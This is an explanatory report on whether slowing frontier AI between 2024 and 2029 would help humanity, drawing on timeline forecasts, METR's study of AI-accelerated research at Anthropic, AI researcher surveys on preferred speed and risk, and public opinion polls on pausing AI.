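# Would slowing AI between 2024 and 2029 help or harm humanity, and how does the answer depend on when human-level AI arrives?

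## What a slowdown is, and when human-level AI is expected

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate reduction in the rate of AI progress. A pause is the extreme case, in which developers stop training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability, for a stated time or until a stated condition holds. People who favour slowing down mostly want to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Opponents argue that faster progress could improve health and prosperity, and many of them doubt that a delay would make anyone safer. Much of the disagreement is about when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Two people with the same values can give opposite advice about the years 2024 to 2029 if one expects human-level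 AI in 2028 and the other expects it in 2060.

### What a pause would stop

The word "pause" covers at least four different measures. The best known is a halt to training systems above a threshold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, so halting it keeps more capable systems from existing, but someone has to judge before a system is built whether it will exceed the threshold.

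A hold on release comes later, when the company has trained the model but keeps it from the public. Customers then see slower progress, but the company may not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, and its staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A hold on release alone would not have affected that work.

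A cap on the growth of computing power restricts one of the inputs to AI development. Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and under a cap, progress continues only as fast as better methods allow. A limit on AI doing AI research targets recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Under that limit, a company could still train and sell models as long as people did most of the research.

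Since July 2026 the usual word for a slowdown has been "pacing", which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI progress, especially AI research done by AI. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Pacing requires a way to measure speed, and the companies have not agreed on one. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own models' record on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the proposal in *AI #196*.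 By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI #197* as a five-part outline for legislation.

All these measures usually target frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which a handful of companies build. A hospital running last year's model could keep using it. A slowdown can be unilateral, when one company or country slows by itself, or joint, when all the leading developers take part.

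### Why 2024 to 2029

The period from 2024 to 2029 comes from a survey question. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers about the speed of progress over "the next five years", and it surveyed researchers again in December 2024. Those five years ended in late 2028 for the first group and at the end of 2029 for the second.

By December 2026, just over half of that combined period has passed. Whether the world should have slowed down in 2024 is now a historical question, but it still has some use because the answers people gave then can be checked against what followed. How fast to develop AI in the three years to the end of 2029 is still an open question. Those years look different now than they did to most of the people who answered in 2023, partly because several companies have since tried slowdowns of their own.

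### Timelines

A timeline is a person's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. People tend to give a single year, usually the median, by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. A fuller forecast gives a probability for each year, because two people with the same median can disagree widely about the chances of a much earlier or later arrival.

Take two invented forecasters, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. Both have a median of 2040. Anna puts 2% on arrival by the end of 2029 and nearly all the rest between 2033 and 2050. Ben puts 30% on arrival by the end of 2029; he thinks present methods will either succeed soon or stall, and he spreads what is left over the rest of the century. For Anna, policy in 2027 is preparation for something fairly distant. For Ben there is almost one chance in three that the next three years are the decisive ones. A table of medians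 would list them as being in perfect agreement. (Short timelines, from here on, means arrival within about five years, and long timelines means more than about fifteen years away. Ben has a good deal of both.)

Forecasts also differ in which event they date. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, among them the first AI with some particular ability, the moment AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Even when the event seems the same, the wording of the question affects the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers revised, compares two results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines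 that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

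The table compares AI Impacts' later survey with three other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, polled a standing panel of experts along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a public forecasting website, and its figures below are from late July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes its November update at length.

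| Source and date | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |
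| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a set list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder list, with a robotics test | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

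The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that such AI will exist before 2100, which its median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held both beliefs would put only a 40% chance on arrival by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median would be some years later. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI down.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI that can run a research laboratory might well come years before machines that can do every job, including plumbing, more cheaply than people. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents, even though it was asked about an event less demanding than HLMI in at least one respect, the exclusion of mainly physical work. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that people with similar training, in the same organisations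 and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive.

Only the AI Futures Project's rows are from after 5 November 2026, when METR published the study that moved many forecasters.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI itself, and whether anything was about to slow that progress. Anthropic gave them access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to train models), records of how efficient its algorithms had become, staff surveys, and about fifteen interviews, according to the text of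 METR's findings that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the models gained as much in the past year as in the two years before it, and also mentions disagreement within METR's team. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

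METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's heavily hedged guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI's help would now be about 1.2. AI mostly assisted human researchers and did little research alone. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

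If METR is right about what sped Anthropic up, then of the measures described earlier, a limit on AI doing AI research would have affected that cause, but a cap on the growth of training compute would not have. A broader compute cap might have affected it in part, since the AI systems that help with research also run on chips. METR also saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the project, and it had little confidence in that finding.

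Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

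The reader therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and some critics doubt that METR can be a real check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models. Its record suggests that it judges them independently. Earlier in the year METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. KSL notes that in November METR added that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not looking for a dramatic result.

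The better objections concern the measurement, and METR raised two of them itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain in real work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. A change of method can also look like acceleration. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, had already found a speed-up on three of four measures of AI progress in general and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. METR acknowledged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The result also depends partly on newer, unreleased models, which is why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model.

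Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published its own research on the question later in November, with richer data than Anthropic had allowed METR to print, and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar metric. This is probably the strongest evidence on the sceptical side. It doesn't refute METR, since one company may have sped up more than another, but it does make treating Anthropic's figure as the speed of the whole field risky. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related point using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than benchmark extrapolations had implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released any in comparable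 detail.

Forecasters shortened their timelines anyway, some by a lot. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported, and now expects what he calls the intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones treats that view as an outlier even among people who worry about AI professionally. Mowshowitz, who is also worried, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

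Kokotajlo's dates have moved before. His group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026 the group had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which draws on The Guardian. Ten months later its forecast was back at 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes. But the group names METR's study as the biggest single influence on its latest revision, so the new dates are subject to the study's uncertainty, and if the true speed-up turns out to be 1.3, the group will presumably push them back again.

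The people who must decide about 2027, 2028 and 2029 don't know how close human-level AI is, and the best recent evidence is both alarming and mostly hidden. Delay would postpone whatever good advanced AI would do, and some people will not live to see it. Delay may also improve safety, if researchers and governments use the extra time well. The size of both effects may depend on when human-level AI would arrive. A year's halt in 2027 could have very different effects if human-level AI would otherwise come in 2028 than if it is more than twenty years away and the halt falls on systems that were never going to threaten anyone. The question is whether the safety gained from a slowdown before the end of 2029 outweighs the harm of delaying those benefits, and for which arrival dates.

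## What AI researchers say about the speed of progress

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers twice whether they want faster or slower progress. In October 2023, slightly more wanted faster progress than slower, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. In December 2024, the two groups were about equal. Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to want slower progress, although AI Impacts has published the 2023 data.

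### Who answered in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

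In a pilot, the team offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The invitations described the survey only vaguely so people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

Only 15% of the people invited answered the survey, which is ordinary for one this big. In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but senior people were an exception. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Those who did take part had views on risk much like everyone else's, and 59.0% of them gave at least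 a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, against 57.8% of all respondents.

These checks compare people by visible traits, such as citations. They can't show whether more worried researchers were more likely to respond than less worried ones with the same career. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, also paid for the survey, which gives sceptics another reason to raise this question.

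To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, and 675 people answered the one about speed.

### The question and the five answers

AI Impacts asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Of the 675 respondents, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% "current speed", 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster".

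The slower options total 34.7% and the faster options 38.4%, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. To judge whether that gap could be luck, we can compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the error from surveying a sample instead of everyone. If p and q are the shares of two camps that don't overlap, and n is the number of people who answered, the standard error of the gap is √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n). Here that is √((0.731 − 0.001) / 675), or about 3.3 points. The gap is barely larger than its standard error, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for the slower camp to a 10-point lead for the faster one, so neither side has a clear lead.

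About three times as many researchers chose "much faster" as "much slower", as The Decoder pointed out in *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, and that gap is more than six times its standard error. Among those with moderate preferences, "somewhat slower" led "somewhat faster" by 7.1 points, about two and a half standard errors. Scoring the five answers from −2 to +2 gives an average of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.04, a small but real lean towards faster, though this arbitrarily treats "much" as exactly twice "somewhat". A simple head count gives a tie, so the faster side's modest lead depends on weighting answers by strength of preference.

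Either side can also claim a majority by counting the people in the middle as its own. About 65% did not choose slower progress, and about 62% did not choose faster progress. A reader who sees only one of these figures will probably get the wrong impression.

Another problem with the middle answer is that "current speed" meant the speed of October 2023. If progress has sped up since then, as most of Epoch AI's measures suggest, researchers who chose "current speed" have had faster progress than they asked for, and anyone who wanted the 2023 pace today would have to choose one of the "slower" answers. Researchers may also have misjudged what the current pace would lead to. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the past eighteen months. AI experts did better than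 superforecasters but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

### What "all projects equally" leaves out

Respondents who followed the instruction to assume that any change affects all projects equally had to set aside worries about rivalry. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and a country that does so may lose its lead to another country. Someone could therefore consistently choose "somewhat slower" and oppose a pause by American companies alone.

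The hypothetical change in speed also requires no treaty or inspectors. For both reasons, 34.7% probably overstates researchers' support for any slowdown that a government could actually bring about. Support for some measures could still be higher, because the question gave respondents no way to say that they were content with the current speed of AI as a whole but wanted to restrain the few companies that build frontier models. They also couldn't ask for slower gains in capability alongside faster work on safety, a combination many supporters of a pause want.

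The answers are therefore most relevant to a joint slowdown. They also don't include respondents' reasons. When AI Impacts asked about eleven possible harms, 86% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. A preference for slower progress could reflect either of those worries as easily as a fear of extinction.

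### What changed by December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. The team received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked the speed question again.

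| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower (both answers) | 34.7% | 34% |
| "Much slower" alone | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster (both answers) | 38.4% | 34% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar: median | 5% | 10% |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2047 | 2042 |

The three speed totals for 2024 add up to 97%. Rounding can't explain the missing three points, even if each of the five answers was rounded before being added, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

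As far as the figures can be trusted, the share of respondents who wanted slower progress stayed about the same, but more of them chose "much slower". That answer rose from about 5% to 9%, so "somewhat slower" must have fallen from about 30% to 25%. Portfolio does not report how many respondents saw the question, but if the proportion was the same as in 2023, it was about 385 people. The rise in "much slower" would then be about two and a half standard errors and is probably real. The fall in the share who wanted faster progress would be about one and a half standard errors and could well be chance.

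The doubling of the median risk estimate exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to estimate probabilities like these in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Portfolio also reports that, across three versions of the question combined, about 51% of respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording.

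The 2023 answers suggest that people did not hold these probabilities very firmly. AI Impacts asked one group about the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a similar disaster, and the mean answer was 16.2%. It asked another group about the chance of such a disaster resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and the mean answer was 19.4%, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. AI Impacts had assigned people to the groups at random, and the 3.2-point difference is more than two and a half times its standard error, so the wording probably produced it. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

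The preprint of the 2023 survey has at least one inconsistency. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median answer of that group is 5%. These figures can't both be right, and a researcher would need to know which is wrong before using them to argue that thinking about AI risk makes researchers more worried.

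Critics challenged the risk figures early. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace replied that everyone who completed the 2023 survey had answered two different questions about outcomes like extinction. Across the four versions of the question, the median was 5% on three and 10% on the other. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't address the concern about who chose to respond, because the answers to all four versions came from the same group of respondents.

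### Do researchers with short timelines want to slow down?

If the arrival-date argument describes how researchers think, those who expect HLMI soon should choose "slower" more often than those who expect it late. No known analysis tests this. In the 2023 preprint, Grace and colleagues compare groups of respondents on timing and on risk, but not on the speed question. Anyone could run the test, because AI Impacts has put the anonymised responses online, and Ben Weinstein-Raun announced a reanalysis with open-source code on AI Impacts' blog in December 2024.

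For risk, the published totals already give a partial answer. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 34.7% wanted slower progress. Even if every person who wanted slower progress was also in the first group, another 23% of researchers saw a risk of at least 5% and still did not want to slow down. That is at least two in five of the people who saw such a risk. The same arithmetic for 2024, with a higher bar of 10%, gives at least a third. (Different random subsets answered the questions, so these minimums could be off by a few points.)

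Many researchers, then, take the danger seriously without concluding that progress should be slower. They may doubt that extra time would reduce the risk, or they may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk, but we can't tell which from the totals. A high estimate of risk alone is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher thinks about speed.

Testing whether timelines are linked to preferred speed requires the individual answers. Each respondent who was asked the HLMI question gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through them. An analyst could use each curve to estimate the chance of HLMI by, say, 2030, split the respondents into those who expect it sooner and those who expect it later, and compare how many in each half chose "slower". Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 answered the HLMI question. If the overlap was random, roughly 415 of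 the 675 who answered the speed question also answered the HLMI question, and the two halves would have to differ by about nine percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The test would miss a weak link but should detect a strong one.

The analyst would have to allow for how AI Impacts asked about timing. Half the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Dividing respondents into "sooner" and "later" halves without adjusting for this would put many people in the "sooner" half just because of the form they got. The analyst would also have to account for region. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. They also gave higher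 median probabilities than North American graduates did to both an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and human extinction (10% against 5%). If they also differ on speed, a raw comparison would mix up timelines with other regional differences.

The result could easily contradict the argument's prediction, because people who are excited about AI may both expect it early and want it early. Such a result would be evidence of how researchers reason, but it wouldn't settle whether slowing down is wise when human-level AI is close, since the enthusiasts could be wrong about how well its arrival would go.

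The differences between the two surveys are weak evidence for the prediction. Between 2023 and 2024, the expected date of HLMI moved five years earlier, estimates of risk rose a little, and more respondents wanted much slower progress. But the surveys sampled authors from different years, and a lot else happened in the fourteen months between them.

### Two other surveys

The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's essay had prompted public debate about the pace of AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that nearly 40% favoured slowing it. The two figures could both be right if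 the lower one excludes researchers who wanted to stop development altogether, who would then make up at least a tenth of the sample.

With 103 people, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about ten points either way, so it's unclear whether a majority of such researchers favour slowing or stopping. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between this result and AI Impacts' 34%, but three differences between the surveys could help explain it. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about global AI progress. Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to preprints, while AI Impacts required publication at one of six selective venues. Finally, the surveys were almost two years apart.

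The Cybernews respondents also had very short timelines. 22.3% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. However, the survey's definition, doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, is easier to meet than HLMI. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. The group had short timelines and leaned towards slowing, which fits the arrival-date argument. But one small sample can't rule out other explanations, and the published totals don't show whether the people with the shortest timelines were the ones who wanted to slow down.

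University College London's survey of 4,260 AI researchers is the largest of the four. Portfolio cites one finding from it, that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with half of AI Impacts' respondents putting at least 10% on extinction or something close to it, because the two questions measure different things. AI Impacts named the disaster and asked for a probability, which makes people consider something they might never have brought up themselves. An open question about one's main concern collects whatever comes to mind first, and a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in forty years may well answer "misinformation". The 3% figure is a reason not to assume that researchers who report a high risk spend much time thinking about it, but it doesn't measure what pace of progress they would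 prefer.

### What researchers are in a position to know

These surveys are good evidence that AI researchers are divided over slowing down, but much weaker evidence about which side is right. The best speed depends partly on technical questions that researchers know more about than most people, such as how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe. It also depends on what people would lose from a delay, whether other countries would join in, and how much weight future people deserve. Publishing machine learning papers gives nobody special insight into those questions. Most researchers surveyed wanted society to give safety research higher priority than it had, with 70% saying so in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Since 38.4% wanted faster progress in 2023, at least a fifth of that group must also have wanted safety research to get higher priority.

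The 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, according to the researchers who ran it, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Such staff can see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders can't, which should make their timelines better informed. They also have money and careers at stake. Some have made their views public in an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but people who sign a letter select themselves, so one can infer little from their number about colleagues who didn't sign.

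In the one relevant comparison from 2023, the median respondent in industry and the median respondent in universities both put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. But "industry" there covers any company whose researchers publish at these venues, and only a handful of those companies build frontier models.

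## What the public says about slowing AI

AI researchers are about evenly divided over whether progress should be faster or slower, but the American public clearly leans towards slower progress. Whether a majority supports slowing down depends on the question asked. In the polls of autumn 2026, about half of Americans preferred a pause to continued development, about two-thirds said AI was developing too fast, and very few wanted to stop development altogether.

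### The polls of autumn 2026

Most of the polling on slowing AI took place over three weeks in September. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that the results came out a day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that many colleagues feared superhuman AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Public First, a London firm, then surveyed six countries for Politico, starting the day after Amodei's essay on pacing appeared. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the figures for all six, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the American ones. YouGov then ran a survey for CBS News, which describes it in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The last of the four polls came from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated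 Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow (2026) reports its results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Sample | Question, as reported | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, released early September | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent AI permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
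| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | Over 2,000 people in each of the US, Canada, UK, France, Germany and Spain | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce risks; or continue, for significant benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue (US: 48% and 31%) | IRTAFAX, Blaze Media |
| YouGov for CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | Views on slowing or stopping AI, and on competing with China | Americans favour slowing; very few want a complete stop; most say the US must develop AI faster than China | CBS News |
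| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slowly | Labow |

The Politico, CBS and AP-NORC polls have margins of error between two and three percentage points, so chance can't explain why 68% of Americans back a pause in one poll and 48% do in another. Some of the gap may be because Data for Progress interviewed likely voters and Public First interviewed all adults, but the questions were also very different.

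### How the wording moves the answer

People can say AI is developing "too fast" without wanting anyone to slow it down. A teacher might say so because her school has no policy on AI, and be content once it adopts one. The two opinions are easy to confuse. For example, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the AP-NORC results by age as the share of people who think the technology "should be slowed".

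Politico's question is a tougher test of support for a pause because it also presents the case for continuing. But it combines two opinions in one answer, since respondents who chose the pause also had to accept that AI is already good enough. Someone who wants much better AI but is frightened of how companies are building it had no option that fully matched their view. In the United States, 22% said they didn't know.

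Some coverage overstated the result. The Romanian news site Digi24 writes that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want to suspend AI development. The Greek version of the same report, To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), correctly calls it a relative majority, meaning more people chose the pause than chose to continue. Support for the pause passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the margin of error.

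Data for Progress got its 68% by asking voters whether they supported or opposed a proposal. Such questions usually get more agreement than a choice between two opposing statements, since agreeing is easy when the question doesn't include the other side's case. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The result doesn't show how many voters wanted only one.

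Support is higher still for making companies prove that their systems are safe. In an October 2025 survey by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 76% of adults said companies should have to show that an AI system is safe before the public can use it, and 12% said they should not (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). That requirement would restrict release but not training. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured a pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Taken literally, such a pause could last for ever, because nobody knows how to prove that a superhuman system is safe. Respondents who pictured something like a drug trial were agreeing to a delay of only a few years, and we can't tell from the answers which kind of pause people had in mind.

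An outright stop is unpopular, as the CBS result suggests. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also reports that a majority of likely voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation at all. The institute campaigns on AI safety, so it has some interest in presenting its own position as the sensible middle, and people offered two extremes and a compromise tend to choose the compromise. It did at least test whether different wording changed the answers. Few Americans seem to object to the technology itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

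Support mostly falls as the proposed measure gets stricter. The exception is the Sanders and Casar bill, which contains a permanent ban but polled twenty points better than the plain pause in Politico's poll. How a question is asked probably matters at least as much as how strict the proposal is.

### When the question names a cost

Most of the polls that mention a downside of slowing AI mention falling behind another country. In December 2025, Fox News found that about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked a thousand registered voters which was the bigger risk. Of these, 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% chose strict government regulations that might let countries like China take the lead, and 23% weren't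 sure. The cautious side led by about sixty points in the first poll and ten in the second. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "careful" sounds appealing and doesn't commit respondents to any policy, while "strict government regulations" sounds burdensome even without the mention of China.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people what AI policy they preferred, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. The group calls this "a 14% increase", which presumably means 14 percentage points, from 19%, although taken literally it would mean a relative increase of 14%, from about 29%. Even after considering the threat from China, two-thirds did not choose the fastest option.

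In the Politico poll, 53% of people in Britain and Canada accepted falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, according to Digi24. Nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if that meant taking risks.

Americans do care about leading in AI, but how much they care also varies with the question. In 2025, RAND published *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. In June 2026, however, 43% told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a high priority. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports.

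Poll sponsors can get results that help their case without asking dishonest questions. The Future of Life Institute and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, each asked about the part of the problem that suited it. TechNet polled registered voters in November 2025, a month after the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI and might threaten America's long-term security. If both organisations' figures are about right for the public as a whole, at least roughly a third of Americans must hold both opinions, because the two shares add up to well over 100%.

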